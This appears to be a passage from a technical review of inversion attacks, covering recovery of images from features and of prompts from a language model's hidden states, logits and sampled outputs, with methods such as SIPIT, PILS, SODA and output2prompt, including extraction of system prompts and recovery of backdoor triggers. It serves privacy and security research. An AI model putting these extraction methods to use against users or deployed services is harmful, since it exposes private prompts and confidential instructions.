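In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) accept that some detail is lost and generate a plausible replacement. They consider systems in which a device sends features to a server instead of the image. They used 68,410 pairs of images and features and needed no access to the network's weights. The method estimates the average image for the given features and how much each part could vary, draws a random sample from that range, and turns the sample into a realistic picture with a modified version of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

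If the generator takes only one step, the result is close to the average image. For ConvNeXt, a modern classifier, the one-step images had a PSNR of 21.87 dB and a poor FID of 50.75. The full process improved FID to 4.19 but lowered PSNR to 20.78 dB, so the added detail made the images far more realistic but slightly less accurate. The detail was still useful, since a separate program for outlining objects scored 65.9% on the full reconstructions and 38.2% on the one-step versions.

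Perera and colleagues also tested a defence that removes some of the features before the device sends them, which lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by two percentage points. PSNR fell to 18.68 dB, but FID rose only to 5.61 and the outlining score was still 60.2%. Someone who intercepted these features would often learn what the photograph shows, but could easily get details wrong, such as the colour of a hat.

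## Recovering a prompt from a language model's hidden states

In theory, a language model's hidden states preserve all of the prompt, whereas a photograph's features usually lose some of its detail. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts almost surely give a model different hidden states at the last token. It also presents SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly but needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every token. These extra requirements matter for both privacy and interpretability.

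### From tokens to hidden states

A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned for that token in training. Each layer then updates the list at every position. These lists are the hidden states, and in GPT-2 Small each has 768 numbers. Attention adds information from other positions to each list, but in the usual decoder-only design it can use only earlier positions. So only the last token's state can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from that state.

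Some of these operations lose information. Layer normalization, for example, subtracts a list's average from each of its numbers and divides by the list's spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) become the same list. A transformer is therefore not injective on arbitrary lists of real numbers. It can still be injective on prompts, because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length.

A toy model shows how the last hidden state can identify a prompt. Its three tokens, a, b and c, have weights p, q and r. The state at each position is the weight of the token there plus the average of all the weights so far. For the prompt "ab", the last state is q + (p + q)/2, or 0.5p + 1.5q. Many pairs of real numbers could replace p and q and give the same result, but there are only nine two-token prompts. With p = 1, q = 2 and r = 4, "ab" and "ca" both give 3.5, so the last state can't distinguish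 them. Changing r to 4.1 moves "ca" to 3.55, and then all nine prompts have different last states.

### Why collisions almost never happen

The proof has three steps. The first shows that the weights that produce collisions make up a negligible part of the space of possible weights. In the toy model, "ab" and "ca" collide exactly when 2p + r = 3q. This equation describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of weights, and a plane has zero volume (measure zero).

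The equations for a real transformer are far more complicated, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that its hidden states are real-analytic functions of the weights, meaning that near every point they equal a power series. If a real-analytic function is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. (ReLU is not real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative inputs but not for positive ones. Most language models use smooth alternatives.) The squared distance between two prompts' last states is also real-analytic, so either it is zero for all weights or the weights that make it zero have measure zero.

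Some designs produce collisions for all weights. For example, "ab" and "ba" would always collide if the toy model's state were only the average. Ruling this out for transformers requires only one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, for each pair of prompts. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off every layer, so the last state is the last token's embedding plus an embedding of its position. They then choose embeddings that make the two states differ. If the prompts differ only earlier, they make one attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the union of their collision sets also has measure zero.

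The second step is that developers start training from random weights, usually drawn from a normal or uniform distribution. These weights have zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero.

The third step shows that training does not move the weights into that set, although gradient descent could in principle do so. Suppose the toy model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is (p − q)²/4. A step of size η then multiplies the difference p − q by 1 − η. With η = 1, a single step makes p and q equal from any starting point, so "aa" and "bb" collide. With η = ½, the difference halves at every step but never reaches zero.

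For a transformer with the standard loss and step sizes between 0 and 1, Nikolaou and colleagues examine a determinant that measures how much a training step stretches or shrinks a small volume of weights. The determinant is real-analytic and is positive when all the weights are zero, so it can vanish only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, a step cannot shrink a small region of weights to zero volume. After any fixed number of steps, the weights therefore still have probability zero of being in the collision set, whatever training examples the developers used.

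### Models that the proof does not cover

It is easy to build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. A less obvious collision can arise from how a model encodes position. The proof separates prompts of different lengths by using the position embeddings that models such as GPT-2 add to their tokens. Many newer models, including Llama, instead use rotary encodings, which affect only the attention weights between positions. In such a model, the one-token prompt "a" and the two-token prompt "aa" have the same last state for every choice of parameters, because attention takes a weighted average over the tokens, and the average of identical tokens is the same whatever the attention weights are. Llama normally avoids this by putting a special token at the start of every prompt.

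The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most developers of language models use the Adam optimizer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the third step to smooth versions of Adam, but not to training that clips large gradients or uses low-precision numbers, both of which are common. No computer strictly satisfies the assumptions, because computers store weights with a limited number of digits. The theorem therefore describes an idealized model, and only measurements can show how closely real models resemble it.

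### Recovering one token at a time

SIPIT works because the first state depends only on the first token, the second only on the first two tokens, and so on. Suppose someone typed "ca" into the toy model with its original weights, and an observer sees the states 8 and 3.5. The observer tries each token in the first position, keeps the one that produces 8, and then does the same in the second position to match 3.5.

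| Position | Observed state | State if the token is a | If it is b | If it is c | Recovered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | c |
| 2 (after c) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 8 | a |

With these weights, "ab" and "ca" have the same last state, so the last state alone cannot tell them apart. The first state can, because it would have been 2 for "ab". SIPIT therefore needs only a weaker condition than the theorem provides, namely that different next tokens after a known beginning give different states.

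For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, SIPIT needs at most T·|V| trials. A 20-token prompt for GPT-2 takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. At each position, SIPIT still finds the right token if the error in the observed state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In the second row of the table, the closest candidates are 3.5 and 5, so any error below 0.75 is small enough.

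To save time, SIPIT uses the observed state to choose which token to try next, rather than trying tokens in random order. It computes how the input vector would have to change to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, moves the vector in that direction and tries the token whose vector is nearest. If that token fails, SIPIT rules it out and continues.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of meaningful text and 10 of random tokens. SIPIT recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds. An earlier gradient-based method, HardPrompts, took 6,133 seconds and recovered none.

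SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It took 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral and 549 for Llama, and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise. That follows only if SIPIT computed its candidate states with different weights from those that produced the observed states, because using the same rounded weights for both would introduce almost no noise.

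### Searching for collisions

The theorem covers all prompts, and nobody can test them all. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distances were:

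| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Randomly chosen texts usually have little in common, so the researchers also tested harder cases. They took the 10 prompts whose last states were closest to another prompt's, added every possible token to each, one at a time, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions.

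That number is ten times the number of token pairs in the vocabulary of Gemma 3, one of the two models in this test, which suggests that the test compared only prompts that were identical except for the last token. For GPT-2 Small, the same calculation gives only about 13 billion pairs. The test is good evidence for the property that SIPIT needs, but weaker evidence that two prompts with different beginnings never collide.

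They also rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits, as companies often do to save memory, and found no collisions. They write that this more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but with 4-bit weights that was true of only one of the three models they compare, Phi-4-mini. The distance rose from 1.27 to 2.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.14 to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. A model with rounded weights can still compute finely graded hidden states, so this test does not show what happens when someone rounds the states themselves.

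### How far apart are the states?

Values that are "almost surely different" can still be arbitrarily close. In the gradient descent example with η = ½, 20 steps shrink the difference between p and q to about a millionth of its original size. The two weights are still different in the theorem's sense, but they might round to the same number on a computer that stores few digits.

Von Strauss measures this risk with the margin m, the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in a set. If every state moves by less than m/2, no two can collide. If states can move by m/2 or more, the closest two can collide at their midpoint. Rounding each of a state's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves the state by at most √d·δ/2, so it cannot cause a collision when δ < m/√d.

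For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096 and √d is 64. The smallest final-layer distance in the table above is 0.620, so rounding to multiples of any number below about 0.0097 is safe for those prompts. In the first layer, the limit is about 0.000016.

Von Strauss tested several Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and web pages and found no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding the states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was deliberately crude, with one scale per layer set by the layer's largest number, so a single extreme value made the steps coarse for all the others. Without this rounding, the states of a few pairs came within 0.01 of each other in the early layers, but none did by the middle of the network.

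A small GPT-2 model that von Strauss trained from scratch kept a margin of about 0.2 times the average length of its states, with no clear trend during training. This is reassuring, but these margins exclude the closest 1% of prompts, where collisions would appear first.

Von Strauss also reports that longer prompts are harder to separate, because the states move less for each token that differs. This may be partly because the calculation divides the distance between states by the number of differing tokens. Two unrelated 512-token prompts differ in almost every position, so the result is small even if their states are far apart. The margins hardly changed with length.

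### More prompts than states

A counting argument shows that some real models must have collisions. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) use this kind of argument in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* Suppose a prompt has m positions with d numbers each, every number lies between −r and r, and the model cannot distinguish values closer than ε. The model can then distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) inputs.

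For a single last-token state, the exponent no longer contains m, so the limit is the same for any prompt length. A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are possible states. Llama-3.1 accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so many of its longest prompts must share a last-token state.

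Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so the count does not show that any two sensible texts collide. It is also not a problem for SIPIT, which uses a new set of 65,536 bits at each position to find just one token.

### A gradient search that can miss

Słowikowski and Majewski studied a different way to search for each token. Their method first adjusts an input vector freely until it gives nearly the observed state, then looks up the closest tokens and tests them in order. If none of them reproduces the state, it picks the closest one. SIPIT, in contrast, checks an actual token at every step.

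On ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Small, the baseline recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. Doubling the number of steps and testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. But 10,000 tokens are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so at difficult positions the more accurate version was close to an exhaustive search. A faster version recovered 35% of prompts from web pages and only 10% from Wikipedia.

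They also ran SIPIT on 100 of the same prompts. It recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token, while their two main versions recovered 73% and 96% and took 17.8 and 30.6 seconds. The states therefore contained enough information to recover the missed prompts, and the search failed to find them.

Common words caused most of the errors. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 should have been tokens that begin with a space, and the most frequent included "the", "and" and "of". The embeddings of such words lie close together, so a tiny error in the vector yields the wrong word. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are farther apart, and these tokens were easier to recover. This is bad for privacy, because a reader can usually guess a missing "the" but not a missing account number.

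An attacker can also check a recovered prompt without seeing the original text, by running it through the model and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. The states match almost perfectly if every token is right, and a single wrong token makes the total error about ten billion times larger. Słowikowski and Majewski present this check as an advantage of their method, but SIPIT includes a similar one, because it accepts a token only when the state matches.

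### When only the last state is available

Many systems keep one vector for a whole text, for example to search documents. Słowikowski and Majewski write that their method applies directly to services that return such vectors, but the method needs a state for every token. SIPIT has the same limitation, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work.

An observer who has only the last state cannot check the first token before guessing the second. Testing a guess means running a complete prompt through the model, and even a nearly correct prompt may not produce a recognizably similar state. The word "hence" in the paper's title is misleading here, since cryptographers believe that some injective functions are one-way, meaning they are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

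Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a program to translate a last-token state into inputs for a second language model, which wrote out the text. They trained it on 640,000 examples and tested it on 16-token passages from Wikipedia. The output shared roughly half of its words with the original, from 46% for Llama-3.2-3B to 64% for Gemma-7B, and usually had the right topic even when the wording was wrong. The method recovered a smaller share of the words in longer passages. Using a second model with 72 billion parameters instead of 3 billion did not improve the results.

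These figures show what one trained program can extract, and a better method might recover more. Still, the program gets only half the words right, even though the state in theory identifies its prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to show that the map from prompts to the model's next-token probabilities is almost surely injective too. Recovering prompts from those probabilities also takes different methods.

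### What injectivity means for interpretability

Researchers often train a probe, a small program that tries to read some fact, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information cannot be the reason a probe fails. This is correct for the idealized model. But a failed probe still shows that the information is not in a form that this kind of probe can read, which is often what the researcher wanted to know.

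The theorem also applies to an untrained model with random weights. Its last state determines whether the prompt is in the past tense, but only because it determines the entire prompt. Reading the tense from that state might require a table of every prompt and its state. Injectivity therefore does not imply that a model represents tense in any useful sense, or that tense affects what the model does.

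*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a related problem with tests of whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers look for the algorithm's variables in the hidden states, swap their values between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If they can use any mapping between states and variables, however complicated, the test can't show whether the network follows the algorithm. With non-linear mappings, outputs matched the algorithm's predictions over 80% of the time even in networks with random weights. Requiring simple mappings avoids this problem but can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

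### What it means for privacy

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that companies should protect them as they protect the text itself. The evidence for this is strong when a company keeps the states for every token and an attacker could get the weights. In that case, a customer's message can still be recovered from the states after the company deletes the text.

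They contrast this with a 2024 paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights do not count as personal data. Injectivity doesn't affect that argument, which is about traces of training data in the weights, not the hidden states a model computes while answering a user.

The danger is clearest when a user's device runs the early layers and a server runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) considers a server that runs its layers correctly but also tries to read the user's text. The attack adjusts the input vectors for all positions until they reproduce the states the device sent, then replaces each vector with the nearest token.

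*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) compares several attacks on such systems. Its version of SIPIT limits the number of trials and returns the best token found if it reaches that limit, so it no longer guarantees exact recovery. The suite's strongest attack uses a trained program to suggest a few likely tokens for each position. Working from left to right, it runs these candidates through the device's layers and keeps the two partial texts whose states best match the observed states. This method is similar to SIPIT but searches a learned shortlist instead of the full vocabulary.

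### Hiding a prompt with noise

One defence is to add random noise to the states before sending or storing them. However, noise large enough to make different prompts hard to tell apart also disturbs the model's predictions. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise on single last-token states. The attacker had to pick the right prompt from a list of candidates. No setting gave both moderate privacy and moderately useful predictions.

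One design concentrated the noise in directions that separate prompts but matter less for predictions. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who chose the candidate with the nearest state was right only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other kinds of noise that did similar damage to the predictions. But an attacker who knew the shape of the noise could ignore the noisy directions and was right every time. The noise also badly damaged the model's predictions, so the design would have been of little practical use even against the first attacker.

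Another noise design spreads the damage to the predictions evenly over all the numbers in the state. With this design, the best attacker succeeded at most once in a thousand attempts in each of the 32 combinations of model and layer that Bell tried. A separate program reconstructed 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean states but none from these noisy ones. However, this design also failed to combine moderate privacy with moderately useful predictions.

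Bell therefore suggests changing the model instead of the noise, so that predictions depend on only a small part of the hidden state and there is more room for noise in the rest. Models of this kind with up to a billion parameters did 6 to 24 times better than ordinary ones on Bell's theoretical measure of how much well-chosen noise can help, though they predicted text somewhat less well. Bell's main tests give the attacker only one state per prompt, while a server that runs a model's later layers normally receives one for every token.

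## Recovering a prompt from a language model's outputs

Researchers have recovered prompts from a language model's hidden states, its next-token probabilities, and its text output. Services rarely show users the hidden states. Some show the probabilities, but most show only text, from which researchers can usually recover a prompt's meaning but not its wording.

### One list of probabilities

A language model's next-token probabilities contain information about the preceding text. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts. Far from the change, the probabilities of likely tokens hardly changed, but the full list of probabilities still differed. Much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

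They then trained an inverter, a second network that turns the probabilities back into a prompt. The target was Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The inverter started from T5, a small pretrained language model, and cut the 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces, treating each piece as if it were a word. After training on about 2.3 million prompts, it recovered 26.6% of new prompts exactly. For the chat version, the figure was 23.4%. Its mistakes often kept the form of a question but changed the names. For example, a question about *Of Mice and Men* came back as one about *The Catcher in the Rye*.

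An attacker can sometimes obtain the full list even if a service shows only the highest-scoring token. Some services let users add a bonus to any token's score through a "logit bias" setting. The smallest bonus that moves a token into first place equals the gap between its score and the highest score. Finding this bonus for every token in the vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt.

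### Compressing the list without losing anything

Nazir and colleagues reduced this cost with a method called PILS. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final hidden state, a list of D numbers, by a table with one row per token, so D numbers determine all the logits, however large the vocabulary is.

Suppose that D is 2, the hidden state is (h₁, h₂), and the four tokens in the vocabulary have the logits h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and 0. For the state (2, 1), the model computes:

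| Token | Logit | Probability | Logarithm of its ratio to the fourth probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.237 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.087 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.644 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.032 | 0 |

The last column removes the constant that softmax hides. Its first two entries are the hidden state, and the third is always their sum, so it adds no information. An observer who keeps the first and third entries gets (2, 3), which contains the same information in a different form. Without the weights, an observer can't tell which form they have, but an inverter can learn to recover prompts from any form that stays the same across prompts.

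For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, PILS would need only about 4,600 probabilities per generated token. An attacker could therefore cover 21 generated tokens with fewer probabilities than the earlier method needs for one. Services can block the attack by removing the logit bias setting, and some have.

These probabilities give the observer a version of the final hidden state at the last prompt token, and another for each token the model generates. SIPIT needs a state for every prompt token, so it doesn't work here.

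### More generated tokens

PILS recovered 24.3% of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly using the probabilities for one generated token, about the same as the earlier method. It recovered 40.5% with 16 tokens and 51.1% with 64. An inverter trained on 16 tokens also improved when given 32.

Later tokens help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt in their answers. In one example, the inverter could recover "afraid" only once the answer contained "fear". The inverter had not trained on requests for computer code, but it recovered 60.5% of them exactly, compared with 16.9% for the best text-only method. It exactly recovered only 13.0% of a set of conversational prompts from Anthropic. Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat. In the same setting, 32.6% of ordinary prompts were recovered from Llama 3 Instruct and 45.4% from Llama 2 Chat.

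Asking a model to repeat its prompt can work better on base models, which have had no chat training, than on chat models. The best of a set of such requests recovered 61.5% of the code prompts from Llama 2's base model, but none from the chat version.

System messages were much harder to recover. Nazir and colleagues report no exact-match rate for them, only two measures of partial overlap. One is token F1, which scores the overlap in tokens from 0 to 100. PILS scored 38.3 and 34.1 on two collections of system messages, compared with 88.9 on ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues suggest that chat training makes models less likely to reveal system messages. Some of the gap probably comes from the inverter's training, since fine-tuning it on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 50.7 and 43.7.

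### Do the probabilities determine the prompt?

In theory, a language model's next-token probabilities almost always determine its prompt. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends Nikolaou and colleagues' proof about hidden states to these probabilities.

For each pair of prompts, the original proof needed only one choice of weights that gives them different states. The extension needs weights for which the prompts also differ after the final normalization and the conversion to probabilities. For example, the two normalized states might be (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). If the table that produces the logits has these as its first two rows and zeros in the other rows, the first prompt gets the logits (2, 1, 0, …) and the second gets (1, 2, 0, …). The two prompts then favour different tokens, so their probabilities differ.

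The rest of the proof carries over because next-token probabilities are also real-analytic functions of the weights. The result depends on the same assumptions as the original, and it doesn't cover services that round their probabilities or show only the top few.

### Searching for the prompt

If only one prompt fits the probabilities, an observer with the model's weights can search for it without training an inverter. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) does this with an algorithm called SODA.

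Gradient descent needs quantities that can change gradually, but tokens are discrete. SODA therefore fills each position with a mixture of tokens, such as 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", and gives the model their embeddings mixed in the same proportions. It starts with equal shares of every token, compares the model's output with the observed one, and adjusts the shares to reduce the difference. After each step, it takes the token with the largest share in each position and tests the resulting prompt. The search ends if that prompt produces the observed output.

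A search like this easily gets stuck, so SODA continually pulls the mixtures back towards equal shares, clears its record of recent moves every 50 steps and restarts from a random mixture every 1,500 steps. Using the logits for one output token, it exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts of 1 to 10 tokens. The best earlier method recovered 19.7%, and SODA without the pull towards equal shares recovered 20.0%.

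The results varied with the model and the length of the prompt:

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 50,257 | 100.0% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
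| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Skapars and colleagues conclude that length and vocabulary matter more than the number of parameters. Their evidence is strong for length but weaker for vocabulary, because only the two Qwen models have the larger vocabulary, and they may be harder to invert for other reasons. Size can matter too. The larger Qwen model was clearly harder to invert than the smaller one at five tokens, although the two GPT-2 models were about equally hard.

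Ordinary language was easier to recover than random tokens. On the TinyStories model, SODA recovered 87.6% of short extracts from Reddit comments and 95.7% of extracts from children's stories like those in the model's training data. With 100 random starts, it recovered some story extracts of up to 17 tokens and Reddit extracts of up to 13, but these examples don't show how often it succeeds at those lengths.

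SODA recovered in full none of 5,000 texts that were 15 to 24 tokens long and contained invented personal details. It found 139 of about 20,300 private tokens, including parts of passwords and identity card numbers. It also recovered six triggers from a backdoored model, using the logits of the outputs the triggers produced. Jane Street's contestants had a harder task because they didn't know what outputs to look for.

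### What a match proves, and what a failure proves

When SODA had the full logits, every prompt it accepted was the original, even when it searched for prompts of the wrong length. This agrees with the theorem, but the tests used only random prompts of at most five tokens.

A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Skapars and colleagues suggest that SODA could defend a company against a false claim that its model wrote something harmful. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so they argue that if a 1,000-step search fails, a four-token prompt can be ruled out with 90% confidence. But 90% is the chance that SODA finds a prompt if one exists, and the confidence that none exists also depends on how likely one was before the search. Someone who was 99% sure beforehand that a four-token prompt produced the text should still be about 91% sure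 after the search fails.

They also varied how much of the output SODA received. These figures are for random prompts of up to three tokens:

| Information about each output token | 1 output token | 25 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Top logit | 1.6% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 logits | 19.5% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 100 logits | 91.8% | 94.9% | 93.3% |
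| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

Hiding all the logits therefore makes prompts much harder for SODA to recover, but showing only a few of them does not. Morris and colleagues' inverter did poorly unless it had almost all the logits. SODA probably needs fewer because it has the model's weights and can test each guess, and because these prompts are so short.

### Why one text is not enough

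In the text-only tests, the model always chose its most likely token, so each prompt had exactly one output. Different prompts can still share an output, for example if the model answers "2" to both "3−1" and "1+1". When SODA had one token of text, 98.2% of the prompts it accepted were wrong. This fell to 48.8% with 10 tokens and zero with 50. A long answer generated this way can apparently identify a very short prompt, although SODA usually failed to find it.

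Most services instead pick each token at random according to its probability. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so without further filtering any prompt could produce any text. A single text can make some prompts more plausible than others, but it can't rule any out.

Suppose prompt A makes a model answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while prompt B gives 60% and 40%. A single "no" favors B, even though A also produces "no" one time in five. More answers make it easier to tell the prompts apart. If 40 out of 50 answers are "yes", that result is about 97 times as likely under A as under B.

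*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* proves a general version of this. The answers a prompt could produce have, on average, at least as high a log-probability under that prompt as under any other. Because different prompts almost surely have different output probabilities, the average under every other prompt is strictly lower. Unlimited samples would therefore identify the prompt, if the service does not filter them or change the probabilities. With a finite sample, a different prompt can still fit better, and telling apart two prompts with almost identical output probabilities could take an enormous number of answers.

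### Collecting many answers

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained an inverter called output2prompt on 64 sampled answers per prompt. It exactly recovered 21.1% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat and 41.0% of prompts to the base model. An earlier inverter, which Morris and colleagues had trained on single answers, recovered none exactly. Using 256 answers instead of 64 made almost no difference, which may be due more to the inverter's limits than to a lack of further information in the answers.

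To recover a system prompt, output2prompt sends the model ordinary requests that no filter would block, such as one for 16 examples of questions the user could ask. It can miss instructions that these requests don't trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt with instructions to act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a futurist. Their method would recover only the historian instruction. In theory, the futurist instruction slightly changes the probabilities of every answer, but 64 sampled sentences are far too few to reveal such a small effect.

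### Reusing the model as its own inverter

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (November 2025) presents Inv²A, a method that uses a single answer when the target is a user's prompt. It assumes that a model which has learned to turn prompts into answers has also learned much of what is needed to recover prompts from answers.

Giving a model's answer back to it and asking for the prompt works badly. Inv²A therefore trains an encoder that turns the answer into vectors for the model to read in place of ordinary token embeddings. The first stage of training teaches the encoder to produce similar vectors for different answers to the same prompt. The second teaches it to produce vectors that lead the model to write the original prompt. The model's weights stay fixed during training, but the attacker needs a copy of them.

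On eight collections of user prompts, Inv²A recovered an average of 10.4% exactly, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. It matched output2prompt's overall performance with 20% to 30% of the training data. It also recovered 2 of 500 system prompts (0.4%) exactly, using the answers to eight questions. The other methods in the comparison recovered none.

### Predicting the previous token

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, July 2026) trains an inverter to predict the previous token, whereas a language model learns to predict the next one. The method needs only one answer and no access to the weights of the model that produced it.

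The inverter starts as a small model with random weights. The target model writes a continuation for each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, making a sequence of 256 tokens in all. The inverter learns from these sequences in reverse order, so "What is coal?" becomes "? coal is What". One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens and takes about an hour on one graphics card. A short second stage uses 400 real prompts and the target model's responses to them. To invert a new response, the inverter reads it in reverse and continues the sequence, which produces the prompt backwards.

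On 100 test prompts for a small Qwen model, Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match score of 64.8, compared with 25.4 for output2prompt. The score probably counts matching tokens, so it isn't comparable with the exact-match rates above. It can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full, because each of those prompts would score 100 on token F1, making the average at least 64.8, and they report an average of 63.6. Their histograms still show a large group of nearly perfect reconstructions.

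Any trained inverter also works better when its training text resembles the prompts it has to recover. Skapars and colleagues trained one text inverter on random tokens and another on children's stories. Given 25 tokens of output, the first recovered 1.5% of new story extracts and the second 29.4%. Training on ordinary text doesn't help recover passwords or backdoor triggers, which are designed not to resemble it.

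### The original prompt or one that works as well

Researchers also use measures more lenient than exact match. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Cosine similarity compares vectors that another model computes to represent each text's meaning. Some researchers ask a language model to judge whether two prompts are similar. All the scores below are out of 100.

| Method and type of prompt | Exact match | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Language-model judge |
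|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' inverter for single answers, user prompts | 0.0 | 25.6 | 90.2 | Not reported |
| output2prompt, user prompts | 21.1 | 56.8 | 96.7 | 82.9 |
| output2prompt, artificial system prompts | Not reported | 36.8 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| output2prompt, real system prompts | Not reported | 6.4 | 89.9 | 65.5 |
| Inv²A, user prompts | 10.4 | 41.8 | 82.1 | 74.5 |
| Inv²A, artificial system prompts | 0.4 | 24.3 | 92.8 | 94.2 |

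Inv²A almost never recovered a system prompt exactly, even though the last two columns alone make system prompts look easier to recover than user prompts. The results on artificial system prompts also overstate how well both methods work. GPT-3.5 wrote all of these prompts from the same template, and output2prompt's scores fell sharply on real ones.

High cosine similarity can be weak evidence that a method has recovered the prompt, because scores start well above zero. In one of Skapars and colleagues' tests, a method that got essentially no tokens right still scored 61.5. Which method scores best can also depend on the measure. Suhail and colleagues' inverter scored far higher than output2prompt on matching tokens, but output2prompt had the higher cosine similarity, 89.4 against 86.1.

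The right measure depends on how the recovered prompt will be used. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone copying a commercial chatbot needs only a system prompt that makes a model behave the same way. An investigator who wants to know what a user typed needs the original, because an equivalent prompt could be seriously misleading.

Suhail and colleagues tested for equivalence directly by giving the recovered prompts back to the model and comparing the new responses with the old ones. The cosine similarity was 88.1. Their inverter can also generate several prompts for one response. For an answer about researching competitors' prices, it produced the original question and six others, some of which were close paraphrases.

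Suhail and colleagues are sometimes generous in judging whether two responses are similar. In one example, the user asked whether it was appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors. The recovered prompt asked about a product "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". They describe the two responses as closely aligned, but the response to the recovered prompt is mainly about suppliers and market trends. An investigator who read the recovered prompt would not learn that the user had asked about fixing prices.

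## Recovering an objective or an instruction from behaviour alone

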